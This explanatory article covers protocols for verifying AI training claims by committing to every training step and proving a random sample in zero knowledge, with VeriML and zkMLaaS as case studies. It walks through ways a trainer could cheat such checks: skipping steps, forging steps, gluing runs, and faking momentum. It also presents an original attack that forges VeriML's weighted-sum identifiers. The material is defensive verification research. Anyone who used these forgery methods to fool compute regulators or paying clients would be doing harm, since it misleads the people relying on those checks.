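# Verifying AI training by committing to every step and proving a random sample in zero knowledge

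## What is being verified, and what are the ways to do it?

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it trained a model when the checker did not watch the training and cannot easily repeat it. The claims cover what data the developer used, how long the computation lasted, and what procedure the software followed. Anyone can test such claims on a small model by training it again. But retraining a large model costs about as much as the original run, and the developer usually wants to keep the model and the data secret.

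A sampled proof of training is a cryptographic check that takes less computation. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of a record of the entire run, so that any later change to the record can be detected. Someone else then picks a few steps at random, and the developer proves that those steps were computed correctly, without revealing the model or the data.

The trainer runs the computation and makes claims about it, and the verifier decides whether to accept them. Some papers call the trainer the prover or the server, and the verifier the auditor or the client. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the common assumptions that the trainer may break any rule, and that the verifier carries out the checks correctly but would like to learn the secret weights and data. A good scheme therefore has to let the verifier catch false claims without revealing the weights or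 data.

A company that pays a provider to train a model gets back a file of numbers, and can use a proof of training to check that the provider did the work. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that a provider could otherwise bill for 10,000 iterations after running 1,000 without the client noticing. Model owners may also want a proof to defend themselves. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) gives the examples of a lender whose model is accused of unfairness and a company accused of copying a rival's model.

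Regulators also depend on claims about training. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications) to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Enforcement relies on developers' own reports, according to Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. States that agreed to limit AI development would have even less reason to take each other's word. Peigné and colleagues cite the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which are backed by inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of tools for regulation and treaty verification, lists cryptographic proofs of training among the tools that still need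 research and development. It also reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale and would prefer that both sides run their checks on a neutral computing cluster they jointly trust.

### Training steps and training states

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one small correction many times. The software takes a batch of examples from the data, measures the model's error on them, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

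w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(w(t), batch t)

Here w(t) stands for the weights before step t, g for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. One update from one batch is called a training step, or iteration.

For example, a model might have a single weight w and predict y as w times x. The weight is 2, the batch holds one example with x = 1 and y = 3, and the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and true values. The gradient is (2 − 3)·1 = −1, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the new weight is 2 − 0.1·(−1) = 2.1. A verifier who knows the old weight, the example and the update rule can repeat this calculation and reject any other answer.

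Real training software keeps more in memory than the weights. Many optimizers, which turn gradients into updates, use momentum, a running total v of past gradients. In a simple version, v(t+1) = 0.9·v(t) + g, and the weight moves by −η·v(t+1). If v was 0 before the step, the example above still gives 2.1. If v was −0.5, it gives 2.145. Both answers are correct for the same old weight and batch, so the verifier cannot judge the step without knowing v. AdamW, which Liang and colleagues name as a standard optimizer for language models, keeps two such running values for every weight.

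Randomness creates the same difficulty. Some training methods switch off a random part of the model at each step, and the software also has to know where it stands in the shuffled data. Peigné and colleagues accordingly include the state of the optimizer, the data loader and any random components in what a trainer must keep in order to recompute part of a run exactly. All of this together with the weights makes up the training state: everything the next step depends on. Once the state is complete, a step is an ordinary function,

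S(t+1) = F(S(t), batch t),

where S(t) is the whole state before step t. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step in nearly the same way, as a function from weights, optimizer state and batch to new weights and new optimizer state. The formula does assume hardware that gives the same result twice, and graphics processors in their standard configuration do not guarantee that.

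The transcript is the ordered record of all states and batches. A run of N steps has N + 1 states and N batches. For a large model, the transcript is too large to store in full, since the weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes per state in a model with 405 billion of them. Trainers therefore keep only some states, called checkpoints, and recompute the others from these when necessary.

A claim about a whole training run breaks into smaller claims that the first state is the one the trainer says it started from, that each later state follows from the state and batch before it, and that the last state contains the model the trainer delivers. A verifier who cares only about what the finished model can do, and not how it was trained, has an easier task. For this, Liang and colleagues have the trainer commit to the final weights and then prove how well they score on text the auditor picks after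 the commitment. The work required does not grow with the length of training. But many training histories can produce the same good score, so their method cannot establish how many steps the trainer ran or what data it used.

### Skipped work and forged work

A recorded step is bad if its end state does not follow from its start state and batch. Liu and Sharma use this definition to count the invalid transitions in a run. The bad fraction, f, is the share of committed steps that are bad.

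A provider may skip work to save money, claiming training steps that it never ran. If it bills for 10,000 steps after running 1,000, it has to invent the other 9,000 entries of the transcript. If every invented entry is wrong, the fraction of wrong entries, f, is 0.9.

Forged work means inserting a false step to change the model or misrepresent its origin. The trainer may still do all the computation it charges for, and more. Suppose it wants a high score on a public test, so it secretly trains on the test questions for one step and lists an ordinary batch for that step in the transcript. The new weights do not follow from the listed batch, so that step is bad, but the other 9,999 are fine and f is 0.0001.

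A thief can do something similar with stolen weights by recording some honest training from a random start, then a single jump to the stolen model, then a little more honest training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with no bad step, in which the thief trains the stolen model for a few more steps and claims that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. The verifier therefore has to check the first state as well as the steps.

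Unlike the cheating provider, a developer trying to stay under a compute threshold runs more training steps than it admits. To hide the extra steps, it has to forge part of the transcript, either by recording one step that accounts for the change in weights made by thousands or by giving a false starting point. Random checks are far more likely to find one of 9,000 bad steps than a single bad step, so a scheme that works well for a paying client may do little for a regulator.

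### Commitments, Merkle roots and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. Suppose Anna wants to predict a football score without influencing anyone's bets. She writes down "2–1" followed by a long random number, and publishes the hash of that text. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. After the match, Anna shows the text, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash she published. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) name two properties of commitments in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*. Anna's commitment is binding, because she cannot switch to a different score later, and hiding, because the hash doesn't reveal her prediction. Hiding depends on the random number, since without it someone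 could hash every plausible score and see which one matches.

A transcript has far too many entries for the trainer to open all of them, so the trainer commits to the whole list with a single string called a Merkle root. With four states A, B, C and D, the trainer hashes each one, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. To show later that C belongs to the list, the trainer supplies C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. This takes two extra hashes for a list of four and only 20 for a list of a million, because each round of pairing halves the number of strings. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by re-running parts of it, hashes each entry together with its position number, so that a trainer cannot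 present the state from step 3 as the state from step 7.

Opening an entry this way shows it to the verifier, and a training state contains the whole model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure by convincing the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

In the textbook illustration of a zero-knowledge proof, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. Anna claims that they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, Anna always knows. If they are the same, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the verifier has strong evidence that the colours differ, but he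 still doesn't know which ball is red.

The soundness error is the chance that a cheat gets through. In the ball game it is 1/2 after one round and 1/2^20 after 20. For training, it is the probability that the verifier accepts a trainer who cheated. In proof systems for computer programs, the trainer turns the computation into a large set of equations and proves that hidden numbers satisfy them. These systems also have a soundness error, but it is so small that users can ignore it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking such a proof typically takes much less work than redoing the computation. Many of these systems are secure only against cheats with limited computing power. Cryptographers call their proofs "arguments", though "proof" is commonly used for both kinds of system.

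The trainer publishes the Merkle root of the transcript. For step t, it then proves in zero knowledge that it knows two states and a batch, that all three are at the correct positions under that root, and that the update rule turns the earlier state into the later one. The verifier never sees the states.

### Three families of verification

A trainer could prove every step in this way, which gives a full zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT). As Garg and colleagues formulate it, such a proof shows that the trainer holds a model and a dataset that match two published commitments, and that the model results from running a stated algorithm on that dataset. The proof can be short. The system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) produces one whose size does not depend on the number of iterations. However, Garg and colleagues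 put the overhead of producing the common compact proofs at a thousand times the training time or more, and in October 2026 Liang and colleagues still called a straightforward proof of every backward pass (the part of a step that computes the gradient) impractical for large language models.

Replay checks training without such proofs. The trainer logs checkpoints and batches, and the verifier reruns some segments and compares the results, as in the proof-of-learning scheme of Jia and colleagues. This is by far the simplest of the three ideas, but whoever reruns the segments needs suitable hardware and access to the weights and data for those segments. Liu and Sharma move the rerunning into a program that runs alongside the trainer, which spares the verifier most of the work. In their practical version, the verifier must trust that the trainer cannot tamper with that program.

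Zhao and colleagues proposed the sampled proof for outsourced training. The verifier checks only a few steps, as in replay, and the trainer proves that those steps are correct without revealing them, as in a full proof.

| Family | Who does the work | What the verifier sees | What kind of guarantee results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof of training | The trainer proves every step | Commitments and a proof | Covers all steps, with negligible soundness error |
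| Replay | The trainer keeps logs; the verifier re-runs some segments | Weights and data of those segments | Probabilistic, and dependent on how closely a re-run matches the original |
| Sampled proof | The trainer commits to every step and proves the challenged ones | Commitments and proofs for the challenged steps | Near-certain for each challenged step, probabilistic for the run |

In a sampled proof, nearly all of the soundness error comes from sampling, because the random sample may miss every bad step. The verifier can reduce this risk by asking for more proofs, but the trainer has to compute each one. The verifier must also keep the sample secret until the trainer has committed to the transcript, because a trainer who knew in advance which steps would be challenged could compute only those properly and make up the rest.

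## How does the protocol run from commitment to verdict?

A sampled proof runs from the first agreement to the verdict as follows:

1. The trainer and the verifier agree on the update rule F, the learning rate, the batch size, the number format and the rule for stopping. They also fix the starting weights and the order of the data, usually through a random seed, a number from which software generates the same "random" choices every time.
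2. The trainer trains the model. It hashes every state and every batch, and from time to time it saves a full state as a checkpoint.
3. The trainer combines the hashes into a Merkle root and sends the verifier the root and the number of steps, N. From this point on it cannot change the transcript.
4. The verifier draws a few step numbers at random and sends them to the trainer.
5. For each challenged step, the trainer loads the last checkpoint before it and re-runs the training from there until it has the states on both sides of the step.
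6. The trainer computes a zero-knowledge proof for each challenged step.
7. The verifier checks every proof against the root. It also asks for proofs that the first state is the agreed start and that the last state contains the delivered model.
8. The verifier accepts if all the proofs pass. A wrong or missing proof means rejection.

The verifier has good reason to insist on a seed in step 1, because trainers who choose the seed alone can train many times with different seeds and keep whichever run they prefer. Every step of that run will still be valid. Step 1 also requires the trainer to disclose the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret. Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training does not hide the procedure, because the procedure is part of the check.

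The re-run in step 5 needs no cryptography, so it proceeds at normal training speed. But it must reproduce the committed states bit for bit, because two nearly identical states have completely different hashes. If an honest trainer's hardware rounds one number differently the second time, the trainer can no longer open its own commitment.

The protocol always requires proofs for the first and last states, because a random sample from thousands of steps would rarely include either end of the transcript.

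### What one proof establishes

For a challenged step t, the verifier knows the root R, the number t and the rule F. The proof shows that the trainer knows a state S, a state S′ and a batch B that meet four conditions:

- S is the entry for state t under R.
- S′ is the entry for state t + 1 under R.
- B is the entry for batch t under R.
- S′ = F(S, B).

Cryptographers call such a set of conditions a relation, and the hidden values that satisfy it a witness. Dropping any of the conditions would give the trainer a way to cheat. If S did not have to match the root, the trainer could start from any weights and prove a correct step unconnected to the run. If S′ did not have to match, the trainer could compute the step properly for the proof and keep a different result in the transcript. If the trainer could choose B freely, it could train on different data from what it recorded. If the two sides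 agreed on an order for the data, the proof must also show that B is the batch the seed assigns to step t.

The entry S(t+1) is both the end of step t and the start of step t + 1, so the trainer cannot pick a convenient starting point for each step separately. If the trainer proved all N steps, the proofs would form an unbroken chain from the first state to the last.

Proof systems translate a computation into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) outlines a general circuit for training. Its public inputs are hashes of the data and labels, and a target for the model's error. The circuit checks the data against the hashes, computes the error, updates the weights if the error is still above the target, and outputs a hash of the new weights. This is enough to prove training from the beginning,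 but proving a step from the middle of a run also requires the hash of the old weights as a public input. Without that hash, the proof doesn't link the step to its place in the transcript.

### A transcript of ten steps

Take again the model with a single weight w, which predicts y as w times x. Every batch holds one example with x = 1, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves the weight halfway towards the label y:

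w(t+1) = (w(t) + y) / 2

Training uses no momentum, so the trainer only has to record the weight for each state. Training starts at w = 2 and runs for ten steps, numbered 0 to 9.

| Position t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State S(t) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Label in batch t | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | – |

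The trainer hashes each of the 11 states and 10 batches together with its position and a random number, and sends the root. It keeps S(0) and S(5) as checkpoints and S(10) as the finished model, and deletes the other states.

The verifier draws steps 3 and 7. For step 3, the trainer loads S(0) = 2 and re-runs steps 0, 1 and 2 to reach S(3) = 3. The label in batch 3 is 7, and (3 + 7)/2 = 5, which is S(4). The trainer proves this step. For step 7, it loads S(5) = 4, re-runs steps 5 and 6 to reach S(7) = 5, and proves the step from 5 to 3 with the label 1. Both proofs and those for the first and last states pass, so the verifier accepts. It has seen a root and a few proofs, but none of the numbers in the table.

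A dishonest trainer might stop after five steps and write 9 for every later state. Its proof for step 3 still passes. At step 7, however, positions 7 and 8 of the transcript both contain 9, while the rule gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for position 8. The trainer could prove that 9 leads to 5, or that 17 leads to 9, but neither pair matches the transcript's entries. It therefore has no valid proof to send, and the verifier rejects.

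This trainer would have escaped if both sampled steps had been good. Steps 5 to 9 are all bad, so the probability of drawing two different steps from the five good ones is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, or about 22%.

### VeriML

VeriML appears to be the earliest full design of this kind. Zhao and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2021. A client supplies the data and pays a server to train the model. VeriML lets the client check the bill and is meant to ensure that the server gets paid when it hands over the model.

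Zhao and colleagues explain that proofs of a few random iterations are not enough without a commitment, because the server could run a single iteration on an arbitrary input, prove it validly, and claim that it was the 10,000th. The server could rule this out by showing the client the real inputs and outputs, but that would reveal the model, and the client could then leave without paying.

The server has to commit first. The client sends it the learning rate, the batch size, a stopping threshold and a random seed that determines every batch. After each iteration, the server records an identifier, a 256-bit hash derived from the new weights. Every N/k iterations, it also saves the full weights as a checkpoint, which splits the run into k groups. Training ends when the accuracy changes by less than the threshold from one epoch (one pass through the dataset) to the next. The server then sends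 the client the identifiers of all N states.

In the VeriML preprint, the commitment covers the inputs and outputs of all iterations, although *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* says it covers "several iterations". It must cover all of them because otherwise the client could only challenge iterations that the server had selected.

The client now picks iterations at random. It sends the server the iteration numbers, a circuit that checks one iteration, and a key for producing proofs with that circuit. The server inspects the circuit, recomputes the weights it needs from the checkpoints, and proves each chosen iteration with a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a type of proof that is short and quick to check. Each proof in VeriML is 288 bytes. The client rebuilds the batch from the seed, checks the proof, and compares the identifiers before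 and after the iteration with the ones on its list, rejecting the training run if it finds any mismatch.

The client can rebuild the batch only because it owns the data. VeriML hides the weights but treats each batch as public input to the check. A regulator who is not allowed to see a developer's data would need a proof that hides the batch too, as in the general relation above.

VeriML also departs from that relation by requiring the start of each iteration to match its commitment only approximately. Its circuits work with whole numbers, so it stores weights with a limited number of binary digits and cuts off the excess after every iteration. The identifier comes from the weights before the cut, but the next iteration starts from the weights after it. Zhao and colleagues note that without a further check, a server could start from a fake state of all zeros, which would make half of the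 calculation trivial. They therefore have the server prove that the sum used for the old identifier and the corresponding sum for the starting weights differ by no more than a small bound.

#### Payment and delivery

If the client accepts, a hash lock settles the payment. The server encrypts the finished model and sends the client the encrypted file along with a hash of the decryption key. The client posts a payment on a blockchain for whoever presents a string with that hash. To collect the money, the server has to publish the key, which lets the client decrypt the model. Zhao and colleagues estimate that evaluating the hash on the blockchain costs about five US cents.

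This exchange doesn't prove that the encrypted file contains the model at the end of the transcript. The server could prove this by including the encryption in its proof, but that would take a great deal of computation. Zhao and colleagues count 25,408 blocks to encrypt for even a small network, and they cite 4.2 million constraints (the elementary equations of a proof) for 300 blocks. At that rate, the network would need about 356 million constraints. They suggest an addition that requires less computation, in which the server commits to a hash of the delivered model and proves that the model reaches the claimed accuracy on a small test set. That would protect the client from a useless file, but it wouldn't show that the file came from the recorded training.

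The client can also abuse the verdict by claiming that valid proofs failed, and the contract on the blockchain cannot easily distinguish this lie from a real failure. Requiring deposits from both sides would discourage them from quitting halfway, but it would not settle who is telling the truth. The preprint leaves this problem open.

#### What VeriML assumes

The basic protocol does without a proof of delivery because it assumes the server is "malicious but rational", breaking the rules only when it profits from doing so. A server that has already done the training gains nothing by sending a fake model and may damage its reputation. Zhao and colleagues recommend a small number of challenges, around 10 to 15, for the same reason, since a server has to skip a large share of the iterations to make cheating worthwhile.

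This reasonably describes a company selling computing time, but a developer hiding training from a regulator may be willing to pay for extra computation to cheat.

The security theorem also assumes that no algorithm reaches the correct result with less computation than the training algorithm. Zhao and colleagues defend this in one sentence, arguing that such an algorithm would make the training algorithm pointless. In an exception they discuss, the server finds weights that already predict every label in a batch exactly. The gradient is then zero and the weights don't change, so the server can record the iteration without computing it. They claim that the proof system would easily detect this, but it is hard to see how, because the end state does follow from the start state and a proof of the iteration would pass.

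A server can also inflate the bill by continuing to train after the model has stopped improving, and every step is again valid. Zhao and colleagues think proving the model's performance at many points in the run would take too much computation, and propose that the client pay a bonus for finishing on time.

#### Six algorithms

VeriML supports linear regression, logistic regression, neural networks, support vector machines, K-means clustering and decision trees. Each needs its own circuit, and circuits handle additions and multiplications far more efficiently than other operations.

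Logistic regression, for example, uses the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−x), which contains a division and an exponential. VeriML replaces it with the polynomial −0.004x³ + 0.197x + 0.5, which stays close to the sigmoid for x between −5 and 5. Support vector machines need divisions and square roots, so the server supplies the answer and the circuit checks it by multiplying, just as one can check 12/4 = 3 by computing 3 × 4. K-means assigns every example to its nearest cluster, so the server supplies the shortest distance and the circuit confirms that no other distance is shorter.

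Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). To check that A·B = C, the circuit takes a random vector r and tests whether A·(B·r) = C·r. For matrices with n rows and n columns, this test takes on the order of n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing the product, and it almost never misses an error. If the server knew r before committing, it could prepare a wrong product that passes the test, so the client chooses r independently and reveals it only after receiving the identifiers.

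Decision trees are not trained by repeating a small step, so the client samples branching points instead of iterations. The server first commits to a histogram of the data at each branching point. Dummy branches keep the client from learning the tree's shape.

The server has to train with the polynomial and the shortened numbers from the beginning, because states from ordinary training software would fail the check. The loss of accuracy was small in tests by Zhao and colleagues. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 95.58% with the polynomial and 95.49% with the true sigmoid. On US census records, it was 86.17% with the polynomial and 87.81% with the sigmoid. But the models were tiny. The neural network had two hidden layers of 128 units each and about 100,000 weights.

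#### How far apart to place the checkpoints

A server that saves a checkpoint every m iterations stores N/m states and re-runs about m/2 iterations on average to answer a challenge, so a larger m reduces storage but increases computation. The server cannot really set m to N/k, as the protocol prescribes, because nobody knows N until the training has converged. Zhao and colleagues use a fixed interval in their experiments instead.

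They consider m = 50 a good balance for a linear regression with 13 input features. Over 10,000 iterations, the checkpoints take up only 10.2 kilobytes. Recovering one state takes an estimated 0.9 seconds, so recovering the states for 13 challenges takes 11.7 seconds, longer than the 6.5 seconds the server needs to compute the 13 proofs. With m = 500, the same challenges would require repeating about 3,250 iterations, a third of the entire run. The server can easily save more checkpoints for such a small model, but storage grows in proportion to the number of weights.

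### zkMLaaS and later work

Huang and colleagues built a similar system, zkMLaaS, in 2022. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, the provider first commits to the intermediate weights from every iteration and epoch. The client then selects some of them at random, and the provider proves it computed those weights correctly.

Either the client or an honest third party generates the keys for the proofs. This prevents the provider from proving an easier computation than the one it promised, because the provider's key works only with the circuit the client specified. VeriML has the client generate the keys for the same reason. This is simple with one client, but a developer who answers to several regulators would need either separate proofs for each or a key generator they all trust.

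In zkMLaaS, the client challenges particular updates (iterations) within particular passes through the data (epochs). *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports that the system needs about 273 times less time to generate proofs than a direct use of SNARKs. Much of that saving may come from proving fewer steps, since proving time falls in proportion to the share of steps the client leaves out, so the figure is not evidence that any single step became 273 times faster to prove. The same survey warns that sampling weakens security and advises users to consider which threats they face before they rely on it. Balan and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 1% to 4% because zkMLaaS also rounds its numbers and approximates some functions.

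Much of the research since the early work on VeriML and zkMLaaS has tried to make proofs of the whole training process practical. Hydra, from 2021, splits a neural network's circuit into smaller pieces and sends the proof of each piece as soon as it is ready, so the verifier can start checking before the trainer has finished. zkDL, from 2023, handles layers and training iterations in parallel. The system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues does not require the trainer to fix the number of iterations in advance. Peigné and colleagues brought sampling back into discussion in 2026, when they argued for zero-knowledge verification of frontier training runs.

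## What has to be committed, and how firmly?

If the commitment leaves out a value that a step depends on, the trainer can choose that value after seeing the challenge, and control over one value is often enough to make a bad step pass.

If the commitment covers the weights but not the momentum, the trainer can justify any change in the weights by making up a momentum value. In the earlier example, the weight is 2, the gradient is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose the transcript gives the next weight as 7. The momentum rule is v(t+1) = 0.9·v(t) + g, and the weight moves by −0.1·v(t+1), so a move from 2 to 7 needs v(t+1) = −50. The trainer claims that v(t) was about −54.4, and its proof passes. Liu and Sharma list only three ways to slip an invalid update into their record: swapping the optimizer state, swapping the fingerprint of the weights, or swapping both.

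| What the commitment must fix | What a cheat can do without it |
|---|---|
| Weights before and after the step | Prove a correct step from some other run |
| The optimizer's running values | Justify any jump in the weights |
| Random seed | Claim that almost the whole model was switched off during the step, so that the weights barely had to move |
| Learning-rate schedule | Claim a rate of zero and record an unchanged state as a finished step |
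| Contents of the batch | Pick examples that happen to lead to the recorded state |
| Order of the batches | Arrange ordinary data so that the model learns hidden behaviour |
| Step number | Run one step and submit it for every challenge |
| Final model | Train one model and deliver another |

In the ten-step example, the lazy trainer wrote 9 for every later state and failed at step 7 because the committed label was 1. If it had been free to choose the label, it would have answered 9, and the step would have been correct because (9 + 9)/2 = 9.

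The agreement at the start of the protocol can fix several of these items for the whole run. In *OVIG*, the dataset and the rules published before training, together with the step number, determine the batch, seed, optimizer settings and learning rate of every step. VeriML writes a constant learning rate into its circuit. A rate that changes during training has to be an input instead, which adds one multiplication per weight, and the proof must use the value from the agreed schedule.

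Fixing the step number requires a commitment to an ordered list. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) calls such a commitment positionally binding if it ties each value to its place in the list. A Merkle root does this when the verifier checks the path to the entry as well as the entry itself.

### Tying each state to the next

A trainer could compute every recorded step correctly and still change the weights between steps. The protocol above prevents this by using a single entry for the end of one step and the start of the next. Liu and Sharma instead record fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state before and after every update. The verifier then checks that each record's "after" fingerprints match the next record's "before" fingerprints. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so the trainer cannot remove or insert a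 record later.

This link matters for an attack that *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) calls gluing, in which the trainer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. If every state has a single entry, the join has to appear in the transcript as a step that breaks the update rule. Secret training on additional data between two recorded states also produces such a step. The paper's tests look for signs that a model has memorized particular examples, and they miss additional data because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. A proof of the affected step would fail even if the verifier didn't know what data was added, but the verifier still has to pick that step.

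The link is only as secure as the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hash the result, which is faster than hashing all the weights. Different weights can give the same result, but they prove that any change the fingerprint misses must alter many weights at once. They rely on replay to catch such changes.

### Tying each batch to the dataset

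To tie batches to a dataset, the trainer commits to the dataset before training. For a challenged step, it proves that every example in the batch is an entry in that dataset and that the agreed rule selects those entries for that step.

With public selection, anyone can work out which entries belong to which batch. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that proves every batch, though its data commitments would work equally well with a sampled proof. The trainer publishes a list of commitments, one per example, sorted alphabetically so that the trainer cannot choose their order. A public source of random bits then determines the training order. This guards against attacks in which the order alone gives a model hidden behaviour on certain inputs.

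Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also offer a version that takes the random bits from the dataset's Merkle root instead of the public source. This gives the trainer some room to cheat, because changing one unimportant pixel produces a new root and therefore a new order. The trainer could try many such changes and keep the order it likes best.

Public selection hides the examples, but a verifier that knows which entries came from which source can see how the developer mixed its sources during training, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) therefore supports both public selection and a private mode that hides the positions of the chosen entries. In one way to build a private mode, the trainer commits to a secret key, and then a public source supplies a random number. A fixed function turns the key, the random number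 and the step number into a list of positions, and the proof shows that the batch matches this list without revealing it. The trainer has to commit to the key before the random number is known, because otherwise it could try different keys until it found a convenient order.

The verifier should also check that the selection rule doesn't repeat batches unexpectedly. VeriML (Zhao et al.) requires the client to check this because repeated batches would make identifiers easier to forge.

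### Testing VeriML's identifier

VeriML does not hash the whole state. The client generates a list of random coefficients v, one for each weight, and the server computes the weighted sum

v·w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

The identifier is a hash of this one number, combined with a random number from a shared seed. Zhao and colleagues considered a plain sum of the weights but rejected it because individual weights can be wrong even when the total is correct.

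The server needs v during training to compute the identifiers, and in the preprint's security analysis it has v before it commits. This appears to be a serious weakness. The following attack is original, unpublished analysis based on the preprint's formulas.

The server does no training for the steps it fakes. It invents a number for each state, hashes these numbers and sends the hashes as its identifiers. When the client challenges a step, the server looks for weights whose weighted sum equals the number it invented for the start of the step, and whose weighted sum after one correct update equals the number it invented for the end.

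Suppose a linear regression has three weights, coefficients v = (1, 2, 3) and a learning rate of 0.5. The batch contains one example, with inputs x = (1, 0, 1) and label 4. The server has hashed two invented numbers, 10 for the start of the challenged step and 14 for the end.

The model's prediction is p = w₁ + w₃, and the update adds 0.5·(4 − p)·x to the weights. Since v·x = 1 + 3 = 4, the update raises the weighted sum by 2·(4 − p). The sum has to rise by 4, so p must be 2. The server therefore has to solve two equations:

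w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ = 10

w₁ + w₃ = 2

One solution is w = (2, 4, 0). The update turns it into (3, 4, 1), whose weighted sum is 3 + 8 + 3 = 14, as required. Another is (1, 3, 1), which becomes (2, 3, 2) and also gives 14. Two equations with three unknowns usually have infinitely many solutions. The server picks one solution and proves the step. The proof is valid and both identifiers match, so the client accepts a step that never took place in training.

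The server can do this for every challenge, so asking for more proofs would not help. Two neighbouring steps don't even need to share a state, because only the weighted sums have to agree. The server could train for 1,000 iterations, deliver the resulting model and bill for 10,000.

The preprint's security argument covers two kinds of forgery. In one, the server invents identifiers, finds a state that fits one of them and relies on the other matching by chance. In the other, it guesses a state without training, and Zhao and colleagues calculate the chance that a random v gives this state the same weighted sum as the true state. Neither case covers a server that already has v and solves for both sums together.

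The client holds back the random vector for checking matrix products until it has the identifiers, but it cannot do the same with v, because the server needs v to compute the identifiers.

#### Rounding and range checks

VeriML stores weights as whole numbers of limited length, so the server cannot use every solution of the two equations. How much this helps depends on whether the circuit checks the weights' size. Without that check, the server can solve the equations exactly in the arithmetic of the proof system, which uses remainders after division by a very large prime.

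If the circuit accepts only 32-bit weights, the server needs a solution in small whole numbers. Three weights have 2^96 possible combinations, which may well be too few to match both sums. The proof system handles numbers of about 254 bits, so the two sums together have at most about 508 bits. Sixteen weights have 2^512 possible combinations, so a model with many more weights should have plenty of solutions. Lattice reduction, a standard method for finding small whole-number solutions to linear equations, should find one quickly. VeriML's tolerance for rounding makes this easier, because the first sum only has to match approximately.

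The second condition is not linear for a neural network, so this method does not apply directly. But the server would still have about 100,000 unknowns and only two conditions to meet, and nothing in the identifier makes them difficult to meet.

This analysis concerns the preprint. The attack applies to the later journal version by Zhao and colleagues only if that version computes the identifiers the same way.

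### Hashing the whole state

The attack fails if each entry is a hash of the complete state. The server cannot recover a state from its hash, so it can open an entry only if it had the full state when it committed. It would also need a second state that follows from the first by the update rule, and the ordinary way to get one is to run the step.

A hash function with 128 bits of security takes about 2^128 attempts to break. A long run gives an attacker many hashes and proofs to try, and breaking one may be enough. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that this removes about 25 bits of security for a run with millions of steps, leaving a little over 100. VeriML would offer much less even if its security argument were complete. Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a fake identifier passes at less than 2^−l for numbers of l bits. With 32-bit numbers, that limit is about one in 4.3 billion,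 and the server can test guesses on its own computers before it answers.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the full hash because it takes a lot of computation to prove. SHA-256, a standard hash function, consists largely of shifts and operations on single bits, which take many constraints. It processes 512 bits at a time, or 16 weights of 32 bits. VeriML's neural network has about 100,000 weights, so it would need about 6,000 blocks for the state before a step and as many for the state after it. The weighted sum needs one block per state. Since VeriML's shortcut for matrix products uses each weight in only a few multiplications, hashing all the weights would probably take up most of the proof.

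Hash functions designed for proofs reduce this work. One is Poseidon, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest for ZKAudit. It uses additions and multiplications instead of operations on bits, but it runs much more slowly than SHA-256 on ordinary processors. This matters in a sampled proof because the trainer proves only a few steps but must hash the state at every step. For a model with a billion weights, trained with AdamW in 4-byte numbers, the weights and the optimizer's two running values per weight take up 12 gigabytes. If each step lasts two seconds, the trainer has to hash 6 gigabytes per second throughout the run. Liu and Sharma report that even with their faster fingerprint, training a model with 2.02 billion weights took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

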